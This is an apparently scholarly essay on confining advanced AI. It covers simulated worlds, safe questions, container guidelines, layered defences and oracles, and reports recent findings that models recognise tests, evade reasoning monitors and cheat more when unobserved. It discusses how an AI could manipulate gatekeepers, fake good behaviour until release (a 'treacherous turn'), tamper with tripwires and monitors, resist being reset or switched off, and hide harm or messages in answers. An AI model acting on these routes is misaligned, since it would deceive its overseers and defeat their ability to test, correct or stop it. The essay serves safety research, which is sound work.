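Chalmers presented the idea of confining AI to simulated worlds at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, noted four rules from the talk: creating AI in simulated worlds, providing no "red pills" (which people take to leave a simulated world in the film *The Matrix*), allowing no external input, and going slowly. Chalmers also said that simulated evolution was "where my money is" as a route to more intelligent machines, so the simulation would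 produce the AI as well as contain it. His 2010 paper recommends simulated worlds as a precaution for AIs of any non-human design.

### From simulation to release

The paper's argument starts from the premise that even people who have tried to build a benign AI will want to check that they succeeded before giving it free access to the world. Checking an AI that has a robot body is dangerous, because the AI could injure people and would compete with them for space and energy. An AI in a virtual world, a simulated environment inside a computer, can act freely there without acting directly on our world.

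The designers write the laws of the virtual world, so they can try to ensure that no action inside it opens a way out. They then watch what the AI does in many environments and examine its internal processing. If they decide that it is benign and would be helpful, they release it in stages, first allowing limited communication and later connecting it to machinery in our world and giving it access to its own code. An AI with undesirable properties stays in isolation. Chalmers suggests in a note that the time to decide on release may come when the systems start to design others as intelligent as themselves. In principle, though, the designers could wait through many generations and inspect the superintelligence at the end.

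### Why a perfect seal would be pointless

Chalmers then objects to his own ideal, arguing that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is useful or interesting to people only if it affects them, which requires at least that they can observe it, and observing it lets information pass from the virtual world into theirs. If no information came out, people could not tell whether the inhabitants had discovered anything useful or the program had crashed.

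That leak isn't necessarily dangerous in itself. Researchers who watch a simulated farmer plough a field learn about the farmer, but a farmer who has no idea that anyone is watching can't use the leak to send them a message. Chalmers worries that the watchers can release the AI. They will presumably be able to give it more access, and many of its benefits may depend on their doing so. A superintelligence might talk them into it. If it had read human texts, it might not even need to talk, because it could model the people watching and behave in whatever way would lead them to let it out.

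Chalmers therefore also demands a seal against information about people leaking in, which Wood quotes him as calling "the key to controllable singularity". Lampson's rules have the opposite emphasis, restricting what a program can send out but letting the customer give it any data. Under Chalmers's rule, the watchers must not talk to the AIs, give them human texts or let them notice any reaction to what they do. To see how an AI copes with a famine, for instance, researchers would do better to start a separate world with a famine in it than to cause one in an existing world, where the inhabitants might wonder why the harvest failed.

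The second seal can't be perfect either, because people design the virtual world and its inhabitants can draw inferences from the design. Chalmers imagines an "unintelligent design" movement among them, which would search for quirks that reveal their creators' weaknesses. He adds that a superintelligence might devise ways to escape based on the "bare possibility" that designers exist. He concludes that the leakproof singularity is an "unattainable ideal" and that a superintelligence that wants to leave a virtual world almost certainly will.

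"Almost certainly" is stronger than this argument supports. A mind that merely suspects it has designers doesn't know what language they speak or what they want and, like Vinge's prisoner, can't find out just by thinking for longer. The need for maintenance is a more practical reason to doubt the seal. In a comment on Wood's report, the writer gwern predicted that a simulation able to grow an AI would need constant data input and meddling, since even far simpler systems keep administrators busy. The inhabitants might learn something from every repair. Gwern also pointed out that ordinary programs have often detected that they were running inside a simulated computer.

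Chalmers thinks the prospects are better for early systems, meaning AIs at or somewhat above human level. He thinks it "not unreasonable" to expect that, with no red pills and no communication, people would have at least an initial period in which they could observe such systems without giving them control over our world. This is a modest claim about gaining time, because he doesn't say how long the period would last.

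In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers says that the danger of leakage is greatest when simulations are observed. He pictures superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulated universes running overnight and collect statistics at the end. People could likewise read only a few numbers from each virtual world. An AI would then have very little room to influence them, but they would also have little evidence about whether it was benign.

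### How the host computer slows an explosion

A virtual world can't run faster than its host computer allows. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. At the higher figure, a host that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second could run 100 minds at human speed, or one mind at 100 times that speed, if simulating their surroundings took no computing power. If the simulated physics used 99 per cent of the host's capacity, it could run only one mind at human speed.

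The limit matters most for the speed explosion, in which machines design faster processors and then run on them. The inhabitants of a virtual world could design a faster processor, but they couldn't run on it until somebody outside built it. Any computers they built within their world would have to be simulated using the host's same fixed capacity. Chalmers first lists this as a disadvantage of virtual worlds, then decides that it "may not be a bad thing", because people could study early systems without worrying about an explosion. Hutter agrees that an explosion on fixed computing resources "seems implausible", even if the inhabitants improve their algorithms.

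Better algorithms might matter more than Hutter allows. If the first AI's software is so inefficient that a rewritten version needs only a thousandth of the computation, rewriting it speeds the AI up as much as a thousand times the hardware would. Chalmers, writing in 2010, also limited his reassurance to the near future, "when our own computational power is limited". A developer with a large modern data centre would have to restrict the simulation deliberately.

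One of Chalmers's designs would also obstruct the rewriting. To save computation, the designers could give the virtual world a simple physics and run the minds as separate programs, as many virtual worlds already do. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would presumably find no brains, and Chalmers expects them to become Cartesian dualists, who believe that the mind is separate from the physical world. They also couldn't reach their own code to improve it unless the designers gave them special access. This kind of confinement would clearly slow the explosion itself as well as contain its effects.

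But a simple physics would make the AIs less useful. Hutter notes that it would be hard or impossible to discover new physics in a virtual world. A chemist there would learn the chemistry the designers had programmed. The inhabitants' theorems would also hold in our world, but we would have no reason to expect their medicines to work here.

### An explosion seen from outside and inside

The plan to watch an explosion and then judge the result assumes that people can follow what they see, which Hutter doubts. He distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers of fixed efficiency take up more and more matter. An outward explosion would endanger people, because they would have to compete with the machines for resources and would lose. A box that held would allow at most an inward explosion, which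 Hutter calls merely "interesting".

At first, people could record an inward explosion and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. If the virtual world ran a thousand times faster than ours, replaying one day's recording at a speed people could follow would take nearly three years. Eventually they could measure only coarse properties, such as statistical patterns. Hutter adds that an advanced society would have good reasons to compress its data and that, according to information theory, perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. He compares watching from outside to watching a black hole from a safe distance.

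The inhabitants might not notice the explosion either. If the designers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside world, if they can see it, appears to slow down. If the designers instead use the extra computing power to add minds, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society might. Hutter therefore thinks an explosion could happen without anyone inside or outside the simulation observing it as one.

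Chalmers replied that both sides would probably notice more than this. He thought that even an inward explosion was likely to have effects outside. The inhabitants would probably have some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with, and changes to their algorithms would produce a difference in kind that they could detect. But he accepted that outsiders are unlikely to observe the whole process. This concession matters more than the disagreement for anyone planning to inspect the superintelligence at the end, because they would have to rely on a history that nobody had fully followed.

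People could keep up with the virtual world by running it at roughly human speed, but they might still not understand what they saw. Hutter says slowing it down would be enough for them to understand it if intelligence has an upper limit and people are already close to it, which he thinks is unlikely.

Hutter also gives a reason to expect that the evolutionary route Chalmers favoured in 2009 would disappoint. In a virtual world with many competing inhabitants, those that want computing resources will tend to get them and spread, until the society consists mainly of minds whose goal is to compete for resources. Chalmers had a similar worry, writing that systems which evolved by maximising their own reproduction are not especially likely to defer to another species, though designers could exert some control by selecting for certain kinds of behaviour. A virtual world could be a good place to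 discover that evolved AIs are dangerous, but that discovery would not give people a superintelligence they could safely release.

### Whether a mind cut off from the world could become superintelligent

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected in the same 2012 symposium that a mind cut off from the world can't become superintelligent. On this view, intelligence depends on having a body and acting on a rich environment that responds, so a brain or program can't have it alone. If Heylighen is right, the leakproof singularity is safe, but only because no superintelligence would ever develop inside it. Any superintelligence that did exist would already have had plenty of contact with the world.

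Chalmers answered that if a body and a culture are necessary for intelligence, designers can supply them, either with real robots or by simulating the body and its surroundings along with the brain. This would take more computing power but wouldn't otherwise affect his argument. He gave a similar answer to another of Heylighen's points, that an AI without values might improve by less and less until it stopped. Heylighen's only reason for expecting this was that values need a rich context, so the problem wouldn't arise for an AI that had one.

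This is a good defence of the claim that superintelligence is possible. It helps the leakproof singularity much less, because a rich environment takes a lot of resources to simulate. In his conservative estimate of how long brain emulation might take, Chalmers allowed an extra century for embodiment and interactions with the environment. The obvious way to give the virtual world a rich culture is to copy ours, but that would break the rule against letting in information about people. The alternative is to simulate a whole society for long enough that it develops its own culture.

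Martin Budden, another reader who commented on Wood's report, thought that even if that worked, an intelligence that had never interacted with people might be so alien that communication would be nearly impossible, and that it would probably see people as jailers. One that grew up partly in human company might come to regard people as "rather dimwitted parents" and feel some affection for them.

### Switching off a simulated world

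A project that finds something safer than its confined AI might want to switch the AI off. Chalmers thinks this "may be out of the question", because if the AIs in the simulation are conscious, it would be "a form of genocide". He takes seriously the possibility that they could be conscious because he leans towards functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on whether it is biological. His 2009 talk may have been less cautious. Budden quoted him as saying that people would "terminate undesirable intelligences". Budden himself found the idea of caging an intelligence repugnant.

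Chalmers's alternative is to leave the undesirable AIs in isolation, slow the clock of their simulation, and work on different systems in other virtual worlds. If one second passed inside the simulation for every million seconds outside, its inhabitants would live through about 32 seconds a year and, if they couldn't see out, wouldn't notice any difference. An AI that needed ten years of thought to find a way out would take ten million years of outside time, so slowing the clock would be nearly as safe as switching the AI off.

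But the moral difference between the two depends on people keeping the machine running. If they turned it off after a century, the inhabitants would have had less than an hour of further life. Anyone who accepts Chalmers's objection therefore has to guard every failed virtual world indefinitely, or until they find a safe way to let its inhabitants out. The number of worlds to guard would grow with each design a careful developer tried and rejected.

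Hutter expects people's attitudes to change instead. He argues that society values life partly because it is hard to replace, and that minds will seem less valuable once they are easy to copy. He suggests it may then be ethically acceptable to freeze, slow down, modify or even kill AIs, provided that they are abundant or have backups. He also believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, so he can't mean that these AIs would feel nothing. His argument explains why people might stop caring about such minds, but it doesn't show that they would be right to do so. Backups do answer part of Chalmers's objection, because shutting down a simulation that people have saved and can restart is closer to pausing it than to destroying it.

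Yampolskiy had argued that people should never release a confined AI, even with reason to believe it benign. Chalmers wasn't sure he agreed. He thought somebody would probably build an unconfined AI of more than human intelligence sooner or later, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. This is a reasonable argument for release, but only if people can tell that the AI is benign.

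### Good behaviour under observation

An AI with harmful aims could have a reason to behave well during testing, since misbehaving would lead people to keep it confined or change it, while behaving well might get it the access it needs to pursue its aims later. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the point at which an AI that behaved well while it was weak or watched turns harmful because it can now succeed. The better the AI understands its situation, the more convincing its good behaviour is likely to be.

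People therefore learn less from a test the more often a harmful AI would pass it. Suppose they think a new AI is equally likely to be benign or harmful, and that a benign one would always pass. If a harmful AI would pass one time in ten, an AI that passes is about 91 per cent likely to be benign. If a harmful AI would recognise the test and pass nine times in ten, the figure is only 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before the test. Repeating the test doesn't help much if the AI recognises it every time.

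Chalmers introduced his ban on incoming information to stop AIs from manipulating their observers, but it also offers some protection against faked good behaviour, because an AI that has never heard of people has much less reason to fake it for them. The AI might still behave well only because it fears its neighbours in the simulated world, who could be as strong as it is. People would be slower and probably weaker than the AI. To learn how it treats such beings, the designers would have to put some in its world and then hope that it treated people the same way when it met them.

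Today's AIs are not ignorant in this way, and they often recognise tests. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when people were testing it. It told safety researchers that it would "prefer if we were just honest about what's happening".

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it has become more common since. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety of two new models, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), who relays these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without putting it into words. The two Astra models did about equally well on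 most of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he thinks such tests are likely to become more misleading over time.

When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that September, it added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also added that readers should consider such an absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

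We could safely judge a model by its test results if it behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, however good it was at spotting tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls such consistency evaluation invariance and argues that Anthropic has published too little about it. Chalmers had suggested examining an AI's processing as well as its behaviour, and Anthropic now does something similar. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, while three earlier models did so in 32 to 36 per cent. cheema points out that we cannot tell from these figures how much the awareness changed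 the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for the better or the worse.

A small experiment on a related model does measure an effect. The LessWrong member peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an added line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
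|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Judging Fable 5.2 only by its behaviour with the line would have underestimated its cheating without the line by a factor of nearly five. The true gap might be larger, because the model may sometimes have suspected a test even when nobody mentioned one. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier research. The line may also have reduced cheating partly by hinting at what the testers wanted. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 both with and without the line, so its better behaviour wasn't only a response to being told about the test.

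The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the information it has received about who is watching, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence for releasing the model. Cheating on a task is still very different from a treacherous turn, in which a model hides harmful aims until it can achieve them, and the experiment doesn't show that Fable 5.2 has such aims.

### What today's models already know about people

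According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, the company trains its models on publicly available information from the internet, information from its partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. This training breaks Chalmers's condition on incoming information before anyone could put such a model in a box. The public internet includes his paper, the rules of the AI-box games and much writing about how companies test their models. It also includes novels, letters and arguments from which a superintelligence could learn human psychology, so leaving out the texts about AI would do little to meet the condition.

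Developers could in principle start again and build an AI without exposing it to any human text. They would have to replace the method that produced today's models with one that nobody has made to work, and few would do so while their competitors kept using the current method. Chalmers foresaw that competition would push developers to ignore such precautions.

An AI from a sealed world would also be much less useful at first. A model trained on human text can discuss a patient's symptoms with a doctor because it has learned our language and our medicine. The sealed AI would start without either, so people would have to teach it about human bodies and how we talk about them before it could help anyone outside. In the process, it would learn a good deal about its observers.

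## Yampolskiy's protocol and layered containment, 2012 to 2021

Chalmers wanted to confine AIs that had no information about people. In his 2012 paper, Yampolskiy assumed an AI that can perceive our world directly, and tried to make it safe by restricting what it can communicate to us. His approach suits today's models better, since their training data already includes a great deal about people.

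Yampolskiy defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it can't communicate without authorisation, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey. This is Lampson's 1973 problem with an AI in place of the untrusted program. Like Lampson's version, it doesn't cover bad advice that people have asked for, so much depends on which communication people authorise.

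### From silence to conversation

Yampolskiy ranked ways of communicating with an AI by security, from no communication to unrestricted communication. An AI that can't communicate is useless, and one that can communicate freely can try any tactic on its operators that Yudkowsky tried on his gatekeepers. According to his work with Sotala, Yampolskiy recommended a level in between, where people ask only what he called safe questions.

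*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how operators would work towards the level of restriction they want. They begin with tight restrictions and keep them in place for a set time. If the AI has been safe, they reset it to its initial state, loosen the restrictions by one level and wait again.

Like Lampson's memoryless rule, the reset stops the AI from carrying a plan from one level to the next. But the operators keep their memories, so anyone the AI won over at a tight level would still be on its side at the next. Sotala and Yampolskiy also mention Good's warning that a superhuman machine might manipulate people into not resetting it. Manipulation may not be necessary, since a hospital that had come to depend on an AI would be reluctant to reset it.

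Good behavior at one level is weak evidence of good behavior at the next. An AI that can answer only yes or no has few ways to misbehave, and one planning a treacherous turn would wait until it reached a level where it could succeed. The procedure would catch a harmful AI that was impatient or not very clever. It is also slow, since four six-month steps would use up two years of a developer's lead.

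### The case for safe questions

A safe question is one that a person could answer without help from a superintelligence. *link ai boxing is news somehow*, a LessWrong discussion of the press coverage of the 2012 paper, reproduces Yampolskiy's example. A scientist has two potential cures for cancer that would each take about three years to develop and test, and thinks they are about equally likely to work. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one works, finding it takes about three years if it is tried first and six if it is tried second, so choosing by coin toss takes four and a half on average.

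Yampolskiy considered this question safe because the AI acts only as a very lucky guesser, speeding up the work without changing what people eventually find. The answer is also a single bit, so hiding a message in it is hard. A group of experts could review each question before anyone asked it.

A project would want to ask more than one question, and a thousand yes-or-no answers contain enough bits for 125 characters of ordinary text. But the AI doesn't choose the questions, and it would have to answer many of them wrong to spell out a message, so this would be a poor way to manipulate anyone.

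Yampolskiy believed that his protocol was verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI had read a full description of it. Cryptographers hold ciphers to the same standard, and it is the right one here because an AI trained on the internet may well have read the description. The protocol also allows only unintelligent programs, not people, to supervise, maintain or interact with the AI, and gives those programs no option to release it.

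One participant in the discussion replied that unintelligent programs can be gamed too. A program with no release command can't be persuaded to release the AI, though it may contain bugs. The same participant couldn't see how anyone would write a safe question about anything non-trivial. Yampolskiy's cancer example seems to be one, but researchers probably don't often face a choice between two equally promising options. The participant also asked what would stop a determined superintelligence from making people want to relax the constraints gradually. This objection is harder to answer, because an AI that gave excellent one-bit answers for a year would give people a strong reason to let it say more, even if it never asked to.

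### Twenty treatments and a hostile AI

A larger example shows how much a hostile AI could do with a safe question. Suppose researchers have 20 treatments for a disease, exactly one of which works, and they can test one a year. If they test the treatments in random order, the working one is equally likely to be in any position from first to twentieth, so they take 10.5 years on average to find it.

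| How researchers choose the order | Average time to find the cure |
|---|---|
| At random | 10.5 years |
| An honest AI names the first treatment | 1 year |
| A hostile AI orders all 20 | 20 years |
| A hostile AI names the first, and the rest are random | 11 years |

Even a hostile AI's ordering takes no longer than a very unlucky random order, which is Yampolskiy's point. The last row also shows that researchers are better protected if they ask the AI for less. If it names only one treatment and they return to a random order when that fails, on average a hostile AI delays them by half a year and an honest one saves them nine and a half years. They can expect to save time if the chance that the AI is honest is above 5 per cent. If they let it order all 20 treatments, that chance has to be above 50 per cent.

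These figures assume that the worst a treatment can do is fail. Suppose that one of the other 19 would cause a catastrophe nobody foresees, such as a modified virus that spreads from the patients to everyone else. Researchers working in random order would try it before the cure half the time. They would never try it if an honest AI guided them, but a hostile AI would have them try it first. Asking for only one name doesn't help, because the AI could name that treatment. Expert review doesn't help much either, because the AI would be choosing a danger the experts had missed. A safe question therefore limits the harm to lost time only if every option is safe to try.

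Safe questions also can't give people anything they couldn't have found for themselves. If a cure depends on biology that no human could ever work out, no safe question will produce it. How much this limits the usefulness of safe questions depends on how long people are allowed to find the answer. The definition sets no deadline, so a question that would take people 500 years to answer still counts as safe, and getting the answer in an afternoon would be worth nearly as much as new knowledge. But somebody must first have narrowed the problem down to a few options, with the cure among them.

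A project trying to gain time would naturally ask its AI which line of alignment research to pursue first. The answer would be harder to check than advice about medicine. A drug trial would show within a year whether the AI had chosen well, but an alignment method may appear to work and fail only later, once the AI it was used on has become more capable. A hostile AI could recommend the method whose faults people were least likely to notice. Researchers who thought they had succeeded would then stop looking, and the harm would go beyond the lost time.

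### What a container has to do

Safe questions deal with what the AI tells people, but they don't stop it from breaking out of its computer. Babcock and colleagues took up that problem in 2016, with tests of early versions in mind.

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues explain why disconnecting the computer from the internet isn't enough to contain an AI. The AI could still falsify its test results, interfere with the systems that monitor it, or alter the hardware so that something of it survives the test. A container therefore has to protect the tests, the monitors and the hardware as well as keep the AI in. Otherwise developers might release a dangerous AI because it had passed its tests.

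The guidelines also call for tripwires, which shut an AI down if it appears to be behaving dangerously. An AI with full control of its hardware could remove them, so the container needs internal walls that keep the AI from disabling the tripwires or finding out what they are. When a tripwire goes off, the system may have to hide some details of what happened from the staff, because an AI that knew people would read those details could use them to send a message.

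Babcock and colleagues distinguish light, medium and heavy containment. Heavy containment prevents the AI from sending any message complex enough to manipulate people. According to Turchin, they think heavy containment would work for a superintelligence and light containment only for limited AIs, but limited resources would lead sensible researchers to choose medium containment. Medium containment isn't cheap and has some chance of stopping an advanced AI. If Turchin is right, a project's budget may determine its level of containment before anyone knows how capable the AI will be.

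The container also has to be practical for researchers to use. If it is incompatible with their tools or too hard to set up, one of them will eventually break something critical to get around a limitation, much as people prop open a fire door that slows them down.

Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws for the main products available in 2017 for isolating one program from the rest of a computer. In the previous two years, critical flaws had turned up in every major product they checked, often enough to suggest that many remained. They thought people could probably eliminate the flaws that a human could find, but they saw no reason to think that any of these products would then withstand something smarter than a human.

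They quoted Schneier's law, that anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break. The remedy is years of review by independent experts, so they wanted the work to begin long before anyone needed the container. A developer who starts building one when the AI is nearly ready will have to rely on a design that few outsiders have tried to break.

Babcock and colleagues were more hopeful about guarding against human weaknesses. They wrote that Yampolskiy had proposed ways to limit an AI's communication so that even a superintelligent one couldn't trick an operator into doing something dangerous. They also said that people had done essentially no work on preventing the AI from hacking its way out. Their hope about communication seems justified for messages that try to persuade, but it goes too far for advice, because an AI could trick the researchers into doing something dangerous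 just by naming the wrong virus to start with.

### Turchin's nuclear plant

Babcock and colleagues proposed combining several dissimilar confinement mechanisms, since any one may contain a flaw. In 2021, Turchin extended this into a model of the best possible confinement, with more than 50 ideas arranged like the defences of a nuclear power plant.

Turchin's plan has four levels. Developers first try to design an AI that is safe in itself. They then restrict its abilities, prevent unlimited self-improvement, and install circuit breakers that activate if it turns against them. The third level is isolation from the outside world, which most people think of as the box. The fourth is a set of measures to stop an AI that has already escaped, which Turchin regards as a last hope.

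The order of the defences is modelled on a nuclear reactor's. Most of a plant's defences are meant to keep the chain reaction safe and steady. Detectors pick up a rise in neutrons early, control rods drop into the core, and if the rods fail, operators can pump in water. The concrete shell and the 30-kilometre exclusion zone are weaker defences for when the others have failed. Turchin concludes that the main way to confine an AI is to prevent unlimited self-improvement, and that once an AI has reached that stage, it is almost impossible to stop.

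Confinement would make it harder for an AI to improve itself unnoticed. An AI that isn't yet superintelligent would need a way to improve itself that it could devise without superintelligence and that its observers couldn't detect. For example, if it built a model of itself to experiment on, it would more than double its use of computing power, and operators could watch for that.

They could also watch for the moment when an AI decides to deceive them. Following the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Turchin argues that an AI can't hide its thoughts until it has decided to, so the thought of hiding them should be briefly visible. That moment might last only a millisecond, and it helps only if people or their monitors can read the AI's thoughts. Turchin says they can't with most neural networks. Today's models write out much of their reasoning, but the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that the monitors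 that read it are not reliable.

Turchin expects confinement to fail eventually, so he wants people to use a powerful AI as rarely as possible. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of 1,000 uses without a catastrophe is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to gain time, because a thousand answers might be enough to cure some diseases and make progress on alignment.

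It is hard to see how anyone could know that the risk per use was as low as 1 in 10,000. To show this by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, developers would need about 30,000 trial uses without a catastrophe, 30 times as many uses as they planned. Even those trials would be weak evidence of safety if the AI was waiting for an opportunity to cause harm.

The number of uses can also be a misleading measure of risk. To save uses, Turchin suggests asking the AI for the code of a narrow AI, one built only to search for life-extending drugs. Turchin counts this as a single use, but it is a terrible question by Yampolskiy's standard, because a 100-kilobyte program contains 800,000 bits in which to hide something. A thousand one-bit answers would count as a thousand uses but would probably be much safer than that one program.

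Turchin thinks the AI's intelligence matters more than either count. He says an AI with an IQ of 100 would not take over the world even if people ran it a billion times, while one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once, whatever they asked it. He admits that IQ doesn't really extend this far. His underlying claim is that an AI below some threshold of intelligence can be useful but can't break its containment from the inside, so people have to stay below that threshold, though nobody knows where it is.

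### Why layers have to fail independently

Adding layers greatly reduces risk if they fail independently, but a shared weakness, such as an argument that could persuade every gatekeeper, can undo most of the benefit. If three layers each fail independently 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. A 5 per cent chance of a shared cause that defeats every layer at once raises the overall risk to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent.

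| Number of layers | Risk if they fail independently | Risk with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

With three layers, cutting the chance of the shared cause from 5 to 1 per cent would lower the risk to 1.1 per cent, a far larger reduction than a fourth layer would bring. A developer should therefore look for causes of failure that the existing layers share before adding another layer.

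Layers of protection can fail together, a problem nuclear engineers know well. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima flooded nearly all of the plant's emergency generators, which were meant to back one another up. An AI's layers might likewise share an operating system, a type of processor or an administrator who has all the passwords. The 2024 survey of AI safety also lists dangers from outside, such as terrorists who break in to free the AI. If they could carry out the hardware, they would not need to defeat each layer separately.

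Some proposals for more layers add little security because the layers are too alike. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a scheme of nested virtual worlds, in which an AI that broke out of one would find itself in the next. Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that the scheme wasn't very promising. If the same software runs every world, a flaw that lets the AI out of one will probably let it out of the others.

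Armstrong and his co-authors also suggested that operators mix in test questions whose answers they know, leave tempting but forbidden resources within the AI's reach, or give several different AIs the same problem and treat inconsistent answers as a possible sign of deception. These checks are better candidates for independent layers because they are meant to detect bad behaviour instead of blocking an exit. But their failures can also share a cause. AIs trained on the same text may make the same mistake, and an AI that recognises tests may detect both the questions and the bait.

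Adding more parts makes some containment arrangements less reliable. Armstrong proposed a chain in which people check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, which checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Unlike layered containment, which fails only if every layer fails, the chain fails if any link does. If each of ten links holds 95 per cent of the time, the chain holds only about 60 per cent of the time. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the chain might replace the problem of building one safe AI with a harder problem involving many.

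The most important shared cause of failure is the AI itself. Unlike a flood, an AI that wants to get out could study every layer and act only when it had a way through them all. The more capable the AI is, the less sense it makes to estimate the risk of escape by multiplying the layers' failure rates. Turchin accepts much of this. The many measures in Turchin's plan could give a relatively high chance of containing a human-level AI, but they may not be enough for a superintelligence, and Turchin recommends them only as a way to prevent one from arising.

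### The verdict of the 2015 survey

Sotala and Yampolskiy had reached a similar view, finding a near-consensus that restrictions imposed from outside might gain time with less advanced AIs but are "useless against truly superintelligent ones". That consensus rested on several authors' arguments rather than on tests. In an interview about the 2012 paper, reproduced in NBC News Clone's *Control dangerous AI before it controls us, one expert says*, Yampolskiy said that people can't fully test confinement until they have a superintelligence, and can't safely build one until they have confinement that works. He thought the best course was to confine AIs that were below human level and improve the methods as the AIs improved. This would find many ordinary faults, though perhaps not those that only a superintelligence could exploit.

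The 2012 abstract described humanity benefiting from "the superintelligence", but if confinement is useless against a superintelligence, as the survey concludes, people can benefit safely only from something weaker. Yampolskiy had never been very optimistic about confinement. In a survey chapter also published in 2012, he reported a general consensus that nobody could successfully maintain it. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he called powerful AI systems uncontainable. More recently, in the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe*, he said he didn't think it possible to control superintelligence "indefinitely". This leaves room for a delay, as does everything else he has written on the subject, but he doesn't say how long the delay might be.

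Sotala and Yampolskiy saw confinement as a useful first line of defence for weaker AIs. They suggested developing ready-made confinement software that was cheap and easy to use. A team that unexpectedly produced a human-level AI might have spent little on security, but it would be more likely to take precautions if it could install them quickly. Its AI might also still be limited enough for simple confinement to work. However, confinement added afterwards is much less reliable than confinement planned from the start, and some developers would not use it because it makes an AI less useful.

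Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended this software only cautiously, because it might give people a false sense of security and lead a team to conclude that elementary precautions had fulfilled its duty. Suppose an experiment has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and confinement halves the risk to 5 per cent. If the team would have run the experiment once without confinement, but feels safe enough to run it three times with confinement, the total risk rises to about 14 per cent.

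## Oracles and answers that can be checked, from 2012

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied oracles, which are confined AIs that only answer questions. People could ask an oracle questions they could never answer themselves, so it could be more useful than an AI limited to safe questions, but its answers would be harder to check.

### Why an oracle is safer but not safe

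A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and with sovereign AIs, which act on their own goals. An oracle is safer partly because it has no limbs or factory, so it couldn't kick down a wall, though it might use a blinking light to hack an advanced electronic lock.

The companion paper also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that can act freely. Libertarians and communists would give a freely acting AI different values, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. They might still fight over who gets to ask the questions. Requiring accuracy also leaves the oracle a choice, since most questions have many true answers and some would serve its goals better than others.

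An oracle could use that choice to serve its own aims. The companion paper compares the oracle to a committee of extremely persuasive people who work together perfectly at high speed. The oracle could offer a world without hunger or disease, so altruistic gatekeepers would be no safer than greedy ones.

Alignment Forum's *oracle ai* describes an argument that an oracle would have aims beyond answering questions. Very few of the things an oracle could believe are correct, so it needs a process for selecting those few, and that process has a goal. Even if the goal were only to be accurate, the oracle could still have a reason to seek power. For example, it could forecast inflation better if it also controlled interest rates.

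People may also be unable to judge the advice. An oracle could design a brilliant technology with a harmful flaw that nobody can detect. Engineers who asked it for a better battery could test for fire and leakage, but not for dangers they hadn't thought of.

The third difficulty is dependence, which can arise even if the oracle isn't hostile. Suppose an oracle has scheduled a national electricity grid for ten years. The engineers who used to do it have retired, and switching the oracle off would cause blackouts. A project that uses an oracle to gain time has to be able to switch it off later, so it would need to keep paying people to do work that the oracle does better.

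### Checking a random sample

The companion paper suggests estimating an oracle's honesty from a sample of its answers. People would ask only questions they could solve themselves, given enough time, and then exhaustively check perhaps a thousand of the answers. They must randomly choose which answers to check after the oracle has given them. This avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because even a superintelligence can't tell which answers will be checked if nobody has chosen them yet.

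If the oracle lied in 1 per cent of its answers, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include a lie. If the sample contained none, people could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all the answers were false. That would be reassuring about a typical answer, but it would still allow up to about 300 lies among 100,000 answers. If the oracle told only one lie, which could be enough if people acted on it, the sample would have a 99 per cent chance of missing it.

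### Limiting an AI and shaping its aims

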